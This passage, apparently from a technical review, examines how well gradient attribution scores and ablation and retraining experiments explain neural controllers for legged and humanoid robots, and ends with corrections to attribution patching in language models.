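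However, they did not calculate any measure of agreement, and their description of the scores leaves out two of the inputs whose ablation did the most damage, roll rate and the joint positions. Only 12 percent of robots recovered without roll rate, far fewer than without roll. Ablating the joint positions was as damaging as ablating sideways speed, but their list of the ablations that reduced recovery most includes only sideways speed, roll rate and roll.

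Two of the 15 ablations changed nothing, because the sideways-speed and turning commands were already zero during forward walking. The two signals the paper names, sideways speed and roll, are both among the four most damaging of the other 13 ablations. Two signals picked at random from the 13 would both land in the top four 7.7 percent of the time, so this result is modest evidence for the scores. The evidence is weaker still because the cut-off of four is just wide enough to include roll.

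Roll rate might have a low score for the hip torque and still be essential. It could act mainly through the other 11 torques, or it could make a small correction to the hip torque at a moment when small errors grow quickly. The gradient could also be wrong. One way to separate these explanations is to replace roll rate for a single step, at moments recorded during a recovery, and measure the change in all 12 torques.

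### Falls that may not come from the push

The result for the joint positions is difficult to interpret without knowing how the robot walks with all 12 frozen when it isn't pushed. That entry is blank in the results table, and the text does not discuss it. If the robot can't walk without its joint positions, it would have fallen even without the push, and the recovery rate of zero would have nothing to do with the push.

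The same doubt applies to forward speed. With that signal set to zero, the robot speeds up until it falls, so it may already have been falling when it was pushed in some of the 22 percent of trials where it failed to recover. Setting the forward-speed command to zero makes the robot stop, so the recovery rate of 0.68 was measured on a robot that was stopping or standing when it was pushed. An ablation that changes the gait before the push changes the test conditions as well as the information the controller receives.

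The replacement values for these two signals also differ from the description of the method. Rush and colleagues write that they held ablated signals at their averages during normal walking. For sideways speed, roll and the rates of rotation, the average is probably close to zero, so using zero instead would make little difference. But the robot's average forward speed is about 2 metres per second, and the table gives the replacement as zero. The robot's behaviour confirms that the replacement was zero, since it sped up without the forward-speed signal and stopped without the command.

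Setting the forward speed to zero removes the information about changes in speed, as holding it at its mean would have, but it also feeds the controller a large, constant error. The result of 0.78 can be compared with gradient-times-input, which also uses zero as its reference, but because of this error it can't show how much the controller relies on small changes in forward speed. The joint positions have the opposite mismatch, because they were replaced with their mean while their scores are relative to zero.

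A harmless ablation does not prove that the controller ignores the signal. Replacing the vertical part of the gravity direction with −1 gave a recovery rate of 1.00, but the controller still received pitch and roll, which determine that part. The replacement also changes the input very little, because the vertical part is close to −1 whenever the robot is nearly upright. At a roll of 0.2 radians it is −0.98, a difference of only 0.02. In ordinary walking the same replacement made the robot turn more, probably because the controller repeated a small error at every step.

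The result for the depth readings is more surprising. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, an earlier study by the same researchers, had ignored them because the robot walked on flat ground. Yet holding them at their mean lowered the recovery rate by 40 percentage points. The distance from the body to the ground changes as the body drops or tilts, and no other input gives the body's height directly, so the controller may use the depth readings to sense a fall.

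Small differences in the table mean little. Rush and colleagues used 100 robots for each point on their recovery curves. If they did the same here, a rate of 0.78 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the order of vertical speed, forward speed and joint speeds could easily change in a repeat. They also give the figure for the intact controller at this moment as 98 percent in one place and 100 percent in another. The losses for pitch and pitch rate are no larger than that discrepancy.

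### Units next to the motors

Rush and colleagues scored three groups of 128 units each: the old hidden state and old cell state, which the LSTM receives from the previous step, and the new hidden state, which it passes to the output layer. They ranked units by how much their scores in the first stride after the push differed from their scores in undisturbed walking.

In the new hidden state, units 13, 56, 101 and 108 stood out. Disabling these four reduced the recovery rate from 100 to 42 percent, although they make up only 3 percent of the group.

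Rush and colleagues also checked whether disabling any other units would have done as much damage. They disabled units in order of their scores and compared the recovery rates with those after disabling random sets. For the new hidden state, disabling units by score lowered recovery significantly more than disabling them at random.

However, this is an easy case for a gradient because only the output layer lies between these units and the torque. If no nonlinear function follows that layer, the torque is a weighted sum of the 128 units plus a constant, and the gradient for each unit is its weight. Gradient-times-input then gives each unit's exact contribution, with no distortion from saturation or fading. The drop to 42 percent is good evidence that units which drive the hip torque matter for survival, but it provides little evidence about whether gradients can be trusted deeper in the network.

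It is also unclear whether the robots fell because the leg failed to swing out. Each hidden unit feeds all 12 torques, so disabling four units could have disturbed the other legs too. Rush and colleagues could check this with the hip angle, a measurement they had available. If the angle decreased from 150 degrees towards 100 when they disabled the four units, that would link the scores to the movement they were supposed to explain. If the leg still swung out fully and the robot fell anyway, the units must have mattered for another reason.

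### Seven memory cells

The scores did much worse on the units that carry information from the previous step. For the old hidden state, disabling the highest-scoring units first did less damage than disabling units at random. For the cell state, Rush and colleagues describe the ranking as somewhat better than random in their results section, but as not significantly different from random in their discussion.

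They therefore searched for important cells by random ablation. They ran 400 trials in parallel, each with its own random set of eight disabled cells. They then added eight more random cells to every set and repeated the trials until all 128 cells were disabled. This took 16 rounds, or 6,400 trials, for each group of units.

For each cell, they calculated the recovery rate among the trials in which that cell was disabled. If all cells mattered equally, these rates would be about the same within a round. Seven cells, numbered 6, 13, 18, 54, 60, 73 and 94, had noticeably lower rates than the rest.

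A low recovery rate alone would not be convincing, because each cell is disabled in only about 25 of the 400 trials in the first round. If the true recovery rate were 90 percent for every cell, about a dozen of the 128 would show 80 percent or less by chance. Later rounds have more trials per cell, but they reuse the earlier sets, so they are not independent repeats.

The follow-up experiment provides much stronger evidence. Rush and colleagues disabled the seven cells together, and recovery fell from 100 to 3 percent. Disabling cells in random order or gradient order didn't bring recovery that low until nearly all 128 were disabled. The result for random order makes sense if the seven cells matter mainly as a group, because a random set of 64 cells contains all seven only about once in 150 draws.

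Rush and colleagues do not report what happens when each of the seven cells is disabled alone, so it is an open question whether the cells can compensate for one another. One inspiration for their work was *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), which tested units singly and in pairs in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Ablating some pairs did more damage than the sum of the two single ablations. Disabling each of the seven cells alone, and then each set of six, would take only 14 more conditions and would show whether something similar happens in the walking controller.

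The seven cells seem to matter specifically for recovery. The robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second, with all 256 old hidden and cell states held at their averages, so it can probably also walk without these seven.

### Why the gradients missed five of them

The gradient scores for the hip torque identified only two of the seven cells, though this is better than chance. Rush and colleagues show the five highest-scoring cells in each group. If they count those five as identified, a random choice of five would include two or more of the seven only 2.4 percent of the time. The scores contained some information about which cells matter, but not enough to find the whole group.

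Rush and colleagues conclude that the other five cells do not drive this hip but contribute to recovery in some other way. This is plausible because staying upright takes more than one leg. Rush's thesis, *Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), reports that both the front and rear outer legs swing out during recovery. A cell that controls the front leg could be essential and still score close to zero for the right hind hip.

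The scores may also have missed part of the cells' effect on the hip itself. A cell influences the new hidden state, which helps set the other cells' gates at the next step. The scores cover only the current step, so they leave out this delayed effect on the torque, whereas an ablation that lasts the whole trial includes it. Saturated gates could also hide part of the immediate effect.

If the five cells act through other joints, they should score highly for at least one of the other 11 torques. If they act on the hip after a delay, their scores should rise when the gradient goes back over several steps. If neither happens, an analyst could test the gradient directly by replacing one cell's value for a single step and comparing the change in each torque with the cell's score for that torque.

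### A stronger version

Most of the missing measurements would need little computation. At 2 metres per second the robot takes about 2.3 strides a second, so one stride lasts about 22 control steps. Scoring all 12 torques at each of these steps takes 264 backward passes. Replacing each of the 176 input signals at each step takes 3,872 forward passes. If the scores and the ablations used the same replacement values, comparing them with a measure of agreement chosen in advance would properly test the scores.

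Guan and colleagues made this kind of one-step measurement on their humanoid, but unlike Rush and colleagues, they did not compute the gradient scores that the check also needs. They defined a fall as a pelvis height below 0.4 metres or a roll or pitch above 1 radian. Rush and colleagues describe recovery only as regaining balance and continuing to walk. A fixed threshold would make their recovery rates easier to reproduce.

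Every ablation also needs a control run without a push, of the same length and scored the same way. The difference between the two recovery rates would show how many falls the push caused. Without this control, the recovery rate of zero for the joint positions is almost impossible to interpret.

The pushes should come from both sides and at several points in the stride. Testing the intact controller and the 13 ablations that change something, with 100 robots for each combination of eight points and two directions, would take 22,400 runs. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, from the same group, used close to that many, 20,400 trials, for a single comparison of controllers. With 4,096 robots running at once, as in training, the runs would fit into six batches. Reversing the direction of the original push should mirror the original result, with high scores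 for the left hind hip. If it does not, the explanation based on the right hip describes a quirk of this controller.

Adding more controllers to the check would take the most work. Rush's thesis reports that the outward leg swing appears across several robot bodies, so the movement seems to be general, but the network's way of producing it may not be. In their earlier study, a controller with no memory recovered better than two LSTM controllers when none had been trained with pushes. When training included pushes, one of the LSTM controllers became the most robust. A robot can therefore recover from some pushes without any memory cells, and the seven cells are part of one network's solution.

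Cell 13 would have a different role in a new network, so the analyst has to compare scores with damage inside each controller. Training five new controllers would take about 54 hours, at just under 11 hours each. The analyst could then see whether sideways speed ranks first in all five, and whether the scores for memory cells are as poor in each as they were in the first controller.

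## Removing inputs and training the controller again

Disabling a signal in a trained controller shows whether that controller uses it. An engineer who wants to leave a sensor off the next robot needs to know whether any controller could do the job without it. The usual test is to train a new controller without the signal and compare it with one trained on all the signals.

### Use and need

Suppose a robot has two readings of its roll angle. An inertial sensor in the body supplies $r_1$, and the joint angles supply $r_2$ as long as the feet are flat on the ground. Training might produce a controller with the command $2r_1 + 0r_2$. If we disable the inertial sensor, this controller no longer reacts to roll and the robot falls. A new controller trained without that sensor can learn the command $2r_2$, which lets the robot walk as well as before. So the first controller uses the inertial sensor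 even though the robot can walk without it.

The gradient scores for the first controller would give $r_1$ all the credit and $r_2$ none. These scores are correct for this controller, but they do not predict the result of retraining. Another training run could have put all the weight on $r_2$, because both solutions earn the same reward.

| | New controller works without the signal | New controller fails without it |
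|---|---|---|
| **Disabling the signal in the finished controller is harmless** | The controller can do without the signal, and so can the task | The new training run went badly, because the disabled controller shows that the task is possible |
| **Disabling it does damage** | The controller uses the signal, but other signals can replace it | The task may need the signal, or the new controller may have learned badly |

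If a finished controller performs just as well with a signal held constant, it already does the task without that signal and doesn't need to be retrained. Retraining is informative only for signals whose ablation makes performance worse. Even then, success is stronger evidence than failure, because one working controller proves that the task can be done without the signal, while a failed one may only need more training.

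### Remove and retrain in image classification

The best-known version of this test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), comes from image classification. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) designed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test attribution methods without feeding a network images unlike those it was trained on. For each method, they scored the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If a method gives the useful pixels the highest scores, removing them should leave the new networks with low accuracy.

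They first removed pixels at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing 90 percent of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with altered ones.

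When Hooker and colleagues removed the 90 percent of pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, retrained networks still reached 66.75 percent accuracy. With integrated gradients, they reached 68.20 percent. Both methods did worse than random removal. Averaging the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image did far better, lowering accuracy to 11.09 percent. Part of the problem was that the basic methods ranked pixels by signed scores, so the test removed strongly negative pixels last even if they mattered a great deal. Squaring the scores alone made these methods slightly better than random.

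Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping only the highest-scoring pixels, but this distinguished poorly between methods. With a tenth of the pixels kept, accuracy was 63.25 percent when averaged squared gradients chose the pixels and 63.60 percent when they were chosen at random. Yet averaged squared gradients had been one of the best methods in the removal test. When inputs share this much information, a network's high accuracy on the top-ranked ones is weak evidence for the ranking.

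Hooker and colleagues themselves raise two of the several objections to ROAR as a test of attributions. The retrained network is not the one that produced the scores, and accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed. Both problems arise with the two-sensor robot. Its score for $r_1$ is correct, but the controller performs just as well when retrained without $r_1$, so the score would be judged wrong under ROAR.

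Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If an attribution always highlights the object, the new network can learn where the object was from the position of the blank patch. They trained a network on only the outlines of the removed areas, and it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for whole images. To avoid this problem, they fill each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours and skip the retraining. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. A robot experiment usually drops the same signals at every step, so the pattern of missing values never changes and can't reveal the answer.

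Removing inputs in a block can also improve a method's ROAR score for reasons unrelated to the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attribution maps, which adds no information about the network but improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also removed 90 percent of the pixels in photographs of birds without using any attribution. Retrained networks reached 62 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 5 percent when they formed one rectangle. The same could happen with robot sensors. Removing all 12 joint positions may reduce performance more than removing 12 signals from different sensors, simply because joint positions are good substitutes for one another. A fair comparison for a sensor group is therefore another whole group of about the same size.

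### Nine types of feedback on a four-legged robot

Yu, Yang and colleagues applied the keeping version of the test to a walking robot in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*. They trained controllers for a simulated A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a small dog, to stand up after a fall, to trot and to bound. Each controller received 64 numbers of nine types:

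- joint positions, joint speeds and joint torques (12 numbers each)
- foot positions relative to the body (12) and foot contacts (4)
- the body's position, velocity and turning rate (3 each)
- the direction of gravity relative to the body (3)

The controller's network had two hidden layers and no memory, and it set target angles for the 12 joints 25 times a second. For trotting and bounding it also received a gait clock, a pair of numbers that run through a fixed cycle and mark the current point in the stride.

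Yu and colleagues scored the signals with integrated gradients, using 25 points on the path from a baseline of zero. At each step $t$, they added up the sizes of signal $i$'s scores for all the joint commands:

$$G_i(t) = \sum_j \left|\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(t)\right|.$$

They then subtracted the average score $\epsilon$, taken over all signals and all steps, and set anything below the average to zero:

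$$S_i(t) = \max\big(0,\; G_i(t) - \epsilon\big).$$

They also divided by the largest value, which doesn't affect the final percentages. For a type of feedback $o$ made up of $h$ numbers, the importance and its share of the total are

$$I_o = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in o}\sum_t S_i(t), \qquad r_o = \frac{I_o}{\sum_{o'} I_{o'}}.$$

Subtracting the average exaggerates the lead of the top signals. If four signals have constant scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first has half of the total. The average is 2, so subtracting it leaves scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the first signal then has the whole total. The formula also averages the numbers in each type instead of adding them, which favours small types with a few strong signals.

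Joint positions ranked first in importance, followed by the direction of gravity, the body's velocity and its turning rate. The types that Yu and colleagues selected as key carried about 80 percent of the importance. These four types are a combined list for three skills. Standing up used only joint positions and gravity, trotting also used velocity, and only bounding used all four. The selection held across 12 separately trained controllers each for trotting and bounding, at three stride rates, and on ground with bumps of up to 3 centimetres. The method therefore gives consistent results, although an error in the method would also recur across these tests.

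They then trained new controllers on the key signals alone and compared them with the full controllers on five measures. For trotting and bounding, the measures were forward speed, heading, body height, body orientation and torque. On average, the key-signal controllers reached 94.7 percent of the full controllers' performance in standing up, 99.1 percent in trotting and 93.7 percent in bounding. The robot took 1.84 seconds to stand up from lying on its back with the key-signal controller, compared with 1.48 seconds with the full one. The key-signal controllers also coped about as well as the full ones with rubble and with a 10-kilogram box thrown at the robot, and the same four types of signal were enough to learn two new gaits, pacing and galloping.

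Controllers trained on only the five low-ranked types reached 11.7 percent of the full controller's forward speed in trotting and 5.9 percent in bounding. For standing up, one such controller did about as well as the full one, so the task is possible without joint positions or the direction of gravity as inputs, although far fewer training attempts succeeded. This is likely because the low-ranked types include foot positions, which contain much of the information in the missing signals. A foot's position relative to the body depends on the leg's joint angles, and because Yu and colleagues measured it in a frame that does not tilt with the body, it also depends on the body's tilt.

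The averages for trotting and bounding are misleadingly high because a robot that barely moves can still score well on height, orientation and torque. If the low-ranked trotting controller matched the full one on those three measures, its average would be 74 percent, even though it reached only 11.7 percent of the full controller's forward speed and 57.3 percent of its heading accuracy. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from roughly 74 to 100 percent, but an average of 99.1 percent is still close to full performance.

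### What the ranking can take credit for

The experiment shows that the key signals, together with the clock, were enough for these skills in simulation. It is much weaker evidence that the scores picked the right signals, because Yu and colleagues also changed the starting poses. The full controllers started each training run from random poses, many of them impossible to balance in. The key-signal controllers started from a few hand-designed poses typical of the skill, introduced to make learning more effective. These poses may have made up for some of the missing signals. Yu and colleagues did train key-signal controllers from random poses, but compared them only by their learning curves, not in the performance tests. An analyst could separate the effect of the poses from the effect of the signals by comparing all four combinations, which would also require full-signal controllers trained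 from the designed poses.

The zero baseline favours the two top-ranked types. The gravity direction can never be all zeros, so it gets credit for its constant vertical part even when the robot is upright. The A1's knee angles have the same problem because they range from 52.5 to 154.5 degrees and never reach zero. Turning rates and joint speeds are zero when the robot is still, so they get credit only when something moves. Recomputing the scores with a standing pose as the baseline would show how much of the ranking comes from this difference, without any new training.

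Yu and colleagues left the gait clock out of the ranking because they were studying feedback, and the clock runs the same way whatever the robot does. When they scored it, it received 28 percent of the importance in trotting and 38 percent in bounding, more than any type of feedback. If the key types of feedback account for 80 percent of the remainder, they account for about 58 percent of the total in trotting and 50 percent in bounding. The clock scored high partly because nearly half of the reward's weight for these gaits was for putting the feet down on a set schedule. The clock may also explain why foot contact ranked low, since the controller can use it to predict most contacts. Foot contact might matter much more on a robot without a clock.

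The most useful missing comparison is with other sets of four signal types. There are 126 ways to choose four types out of nine, and many sets might work because the key signals correlate with all the others. In Hooker and colleagues' test, networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels did nearly as well as networks trained on the best-scoring tenth. Training controllers on ten random sets of four types would show whether the ranking beats chance. The failure of the five low-ranked types suggests that the ranking beats chance for trotting and bounding, but those five types are only one alternative set.

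### Removing one group at a time

In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) removed inputs and trained the controller again on ANYmal, the robot that Rush and colleagues used. The controller moves the robot across an obstacle course with boxes, gaps and stairs. They set one group of inputs to zero throughout training and measured how often the robot completed the course after 5,000 rounds of training. Four controllers trained with all the inputs gave a 90 percent prediction interval for the completion rate with a lower bound of 87.3 percent.

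| Input removed in training | Courses completed |
|---|---|
| 12 joint positions | 0% |
| Body velocity | 9.8% |
| Previous command | 18.7% |
| Roll and pitch | 75.3% |
| 12 joint speeds | 76.9% |
| Turning rates | 82.1% |
| Foot contacts | 86.0% |
| History of ten earlier states | 88.2% |

Joint positions and body velocity mattered most, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' ranking. The previous command mattered almost as much, but it was not among their nine types of signal, so their ranking could not include it.

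Turning rates may be a signal that a controller uses but the task does not need. Rush and colleagues' already trained controller rarely recovered from a push without the roll rate. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues trained a new controller without turning rates, and it still completed 82 percent of courses. The tasks are too different to compare these results directly, because a controller trained without turning rates might also fail to recover from a hard sideways push.

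The small losses in the table are uncertain. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues compared three measures for each removed input, so one or two results would fall outside a 90 percent interval by chance. The loss from removing foot contacts is only about one percentage point beyond the interval. The large losses are clearly real, but they were measured after 5,000 rounds of training and a full run lasted 20,000, so a controller without body velocity might catch up later.

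If the controller's input includes a history of earlier states, that history contains old copies of the signal. Unless the experimenter removes those copies too, the retrained controller can use a reading that is one step old, and the test will understate how much the task depends on the signal.

### Humanoids without inertial sensors

In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk without its inertial sensor, which normally supplies the direction of gravity and the turning rate. They trained five controllers for each set of inputs.

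| Inputs besides joint positions and speeds | Robots that stayed up | Error in walking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor and previous command | 96.1% | 0.337 m/s |
| Previous command | 90.4% | 0.387 m/s |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.441 m/s |

Walking therefore doesn't need an inertial sensor, although the robot is less reliable without one. Joint measurements can replace it because they carry information about the ground. When a foot is flat on the floor, the leg's joint angles indicate how far the body leans. The difference between a joint's commanded and measured angles indicates the load on that joint. The controller can compute this difference only if it receives its previous command as an input.

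Bhatt and colleagues tested this explanation by training a separate network to estimate the inertial readings from the controller's inputs. Its error was 0.212 when those inputs included the inertial sensor, 0.330 without the sensor, and 0.406 without either the sensor or the previous command. The survival rates reflect only part of this loss. In one simulated example with a large push, the controller with neither input failed to recover, while the other two recovered. The controller that lacked only the inertial sensor also walked and withstood pushes on the real robot.

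Without the previous command as an input, the humanoid's survival rate fell by 1.3 points, whereas ANYmal completed less than a fifth of its courses. A retraining result applies to one robot and one task. Even the humanoid's full controller didn't receive the body's velocity, one of Yu and colleagues' four key input types.

### A signal that adds no information

A controller trained without a signal can do badly even when its other inputs contain all the information in that signal. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, trained the same model of humanoid to balance on one leg. Four of the controller's 463 inputs describe the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass relative to the supporting foot. When they removed these four inputs and trained again, the share of test motions with a clean one-legged stance fell from 98.9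 to 55.6 percent without sensor noise, and from 61.8 to 8.6 percent with it. Removing only the velocity gave 66.7 percent without noise.

The robot computes the four numbers from its joint sensors, its inertial sensor and the known masses of its parts. The new controller still received all those sensor readings, so it could in principle have computed the numbers itself, but it did not learn to do so well enough. The result is a strong reason to supply the four numbers, since they require no extra hardware, but it does not show that the task needs information the other signals lack.

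Zhou and colleagues trained one controller for each condition. The 43-point fall in success rate is a difference of 39 of the 90 test motions, far more than the choice of test motions could explain by chance. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because the success rate varied widely even between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. They used the same procedure to choose the best checkpoint for each condition, which makes the comparison fairer, but several training runs per condition would be more convincing.

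Bhatt and colleagues' estimator suggests a way to tell whether a retrained controller fails because it lacks information or because the task has become harder to learn. If a small network can accurately predict the removed signal from the remaining ones, they still contain its information, so the failure suggests a learning problem. Longer training or a larger network may then fix it. If the prediction is poor, the removed signal probably carries information that the other sensors do not.

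### Inputs that do harm

Removing an input can also improve a controller. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes how this can happen in robot arms that learn from demonstrations with camera images and joint readings. The controller can memorise which movement followed each arm position in the demonstrations and make little use of the images. It then does well on the layouts it was trained on but fails when someone moves the objects. Ablating the joint readings in such a controller would greatly worsen its performance, because it relies mainly on them. Showing that a controller without joint readings handles new layouts better would require retraining it without them and testing it on new layouts.

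*Let It Be Simple* found the opposite. The version of its vision-language-action model without the arm's state failed in closed loop, so neither result justifies a general rule about joint readings.

### When retraining is worth the cost

The controller from Gagné-Labelle and colleagues takes about four hours to train on one consumer graphics card. Removing nine groups of signals one at a time, with five training runs for each group and five for the full controller, would take about 200 hours, or just over eight days. Retraining the controller from Rush and colleagues once for each of its 176 signals would take about 80 days on one card. Tests on image networks have needed even more computing. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 of these networks. Rong and colleagues measured 3,903 seconds for one evaluation with retraining, compared with 33 seconds for their method without it.

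Retraining is worth the effort when the result will decide which hardware goes on the robot, or when a signal is exact in simulation but hard to measure on a real machine. Body velocity is the clearest example of such a signal, since the robot has to estimate it from other sensors and the estimate drifts. An engineer can save time by first disabling each sensor group in the finished controller, then retraining without a group only if disabling it hurt performance. If two groups might replace each other, as roll and turning rate might, one of the new controllers should be trained without both.

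A controller retrained without an input may work differently from the original, so retraining is the wrong test for finding out why a particular robot fell or whether its attribution scores are correct. Retraining is also little help in predicting what happens when a sensor fails in the middle of a walk, because the robot has to keep going with the controller it already has. The relevant experiment here is to disable the sensor's input to that controller.

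## Checking gradient estimates for thousands of internal units

Replacing one internal number at one control step takes a single run through the network, so an analyst can measure every one-step effect in a small controller directly instead of estimating it with gradients. Rush and colleagues' walking controller has 768 hidden units and carries forward 256 memory values. Replacing each of these 1,024 numbers at every step of a 22-step stride takes about 22,500 runs, as many as the robot performs in eight minutes of walking.

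Checking every unit takes much longer in a large network. One run of the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ took 0.08 seconds in the masking experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. At that speed, replacing 10,000 of its units one at a time, at 100 recorded moments, would take about 22 hours. Language models can require even more runs, because each unit has a separate value for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron values in one large language model reading a single text of 1,024 tokens.

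### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures a unit's effect by giving it the value it had on another input. The experimenter runs the network on both inputs and stores every unit's value. If unit $i$ has the value $a_i$ on the input being explained and $a'_i$ on the other one, its effect on the output $F$ is

$$\Delta_i = F(a) - F(a \text{ with } a_i = a'_i),$$

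where the network recomputes everything that depends on unit $i$. This is an ablation with a replacement value from another run. The two inputs usually differ in one respect only, so the result shows which units carry that difference. For a walking robot, an experimenter could restart the simulator twice from the same saved state, push the robot in one copy, and patch values between the two copies at the next control step.

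Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient:

$$A_i = (a_i - a'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

When $a'_i = 0$, this is gradient-times-input. Two forward passes give all the values and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the method needs three passes regardless of the number of units. Nanda introduced the method for language models in *Attribution Patching* because activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every measurement.

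Most of the evidence on the accuracy of these estimates comes from language models, and some of it may not apply to controllers. Language models mostly use smooth nonlinear functions, whereas many controllers use ReLUs and clip their torques. A researcher can change a single word in a sentence, but a robot in a different posture differs in almost every sensor reading, so the replacement values are further from the originals and a linear estimate is less accurate. Even a perfect estimate of a unit's effect on one time step would not give its effect on a robot's whole rollout.

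### Early checks on language models

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated effects with measured ones in a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They patched the connections between components instead of single units. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

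The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That is doubtful, because a weak correlation also flattens the line. An $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be about 0.52 if the estimates and the measurements had the same spread. The main problem was scatter. Attribution patching did greatly overestimate the effects of a few connections, because the output levelled off between the two values and the slope at the start was too steep.

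The rankings were more useful than the individual estimates. Researchers had earlier found the mechanism for each of three tasks by hand. On two of them, keeping the highest-scoring connections recovered that mechanism better than a much slower search based on activation patching. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-found mechanisms are imperfect.

They also had to avoid a target that makes every estimate zero. A measure of the distance between the patched and original outputs is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient at that point is zero for every unit. The squared change in a robot's torque has the same problem, but the torque itself does not.

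Kramár and colleagues looked for important units with low scores and traced the low scores to saturation and cancellation. The saturation was in the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token and are often close to 0 or 1. To correct for this, they recomputed the weights exactly after each replacement and used the gradient only for the rest of the network. An analyst could treat an LSTM's gates the same way, by calculating each gate's new value exactly and multiplying the change by the gradient with respect to that gate.

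To reduce cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the magnitudes of the resulting scores. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer. Cancellation tended to depend on the particular text, so the fix helped less when they averaged over many texts.

The researchers worried more about missing units than about inflated scores. They could find inflated scores by measuring the top-scoring units exactly, but a unit with a wrongly low score would not be selected for measurement.

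### Splitting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of an estimate into two parts. Let $d = a - a'$ be the difference between the unit's two values and $g$ the gradient. Then

$$\Delta = g \cdot d \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^\top H d \;+\; \text{remainder}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the values change. The term containing $H$, called the curvature term, grows with the square of $d$. If the curvature changes smoothly, the remainder grows no faster than the cube of $d$, so for small replacements almost all of the error comes from the curvature term.

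Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

$$R = \frac{|d^\top H d|}{2\,|g \cdot d|}.$$

A high score means the gradient estimate may be inaccurate, despite the score's name. At a score of 0.1, the curvature term would change the estimate by a tenth, and at 1 it would either double the estimate or cancel it.

For 10,000 units the Hessian has 100 million entries, but the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product $Hd$, which describes how the gradient changes as the values move along $d$. Software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $d$, and runs a second backward pass from the result to get $Hd$. The correction is half the dot product of $Hd$ and $d$. On Zhang and Wang's hardware, the whole calculation took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

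For the two-signal controller $\tanh(2v + r)$ at $v = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, the gradient estimate for zeroing speed is 0.305. The second derivative is −2.034, so the correction adds $\tfrac12 \times 0.5^2 \times 2.034 = 0.254$. This brings the estimate to 0.559, much closer to the true effect of 0.636. The reliability score is $0.254/0.305 = 0.83$, high enough to clearly mark the uncorrected estimate as unreliable. Roll's score is 0.17, and its uncorrected estimate was already fairly good.

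| Effect of zeroing one signal | Speed | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.305 | 0.061 |
| With one correction | 0.559 | 0.071 |
| With the replacement split into two corrected steps | 0.629 | 0.072 |
| True effect | 0.636 | 0.072 |

Splitting the replacement into steps works because the correction fits a parabola to the output, and a parabola follows the true curve more closely over a short distance. With $K$ steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

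The reliability score can identify an estimate that the correction cannot fix. After the hard push raised sideways speed to 2, the estimated effect of zeroing speed was about 0.004, while the true effect was 0.80. One correction raised the estimate only to 0.018, but the reliability score was 4.0, so the analyst would know to measure the effect directly.

In a ReLU network, the reliability score can miss large errors because a ReLU is made of straight pieces and has no curvature except at its corner. For the unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10, the estimate at an input of 10.1 is about 100 times too large, but the reliability score is zero. A low score suggests that the estimate is accurate only if the functions between the unit and the output are smooth.

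Most of the curvature arises later in the network, not in a unit's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the unit's own, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting estimates with the unit's own curvature gave errors of more than 750 percent, far worse than no correction.

### Error rates before and after correction

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Tasks included completing factual statements and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each text, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest measured effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

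| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

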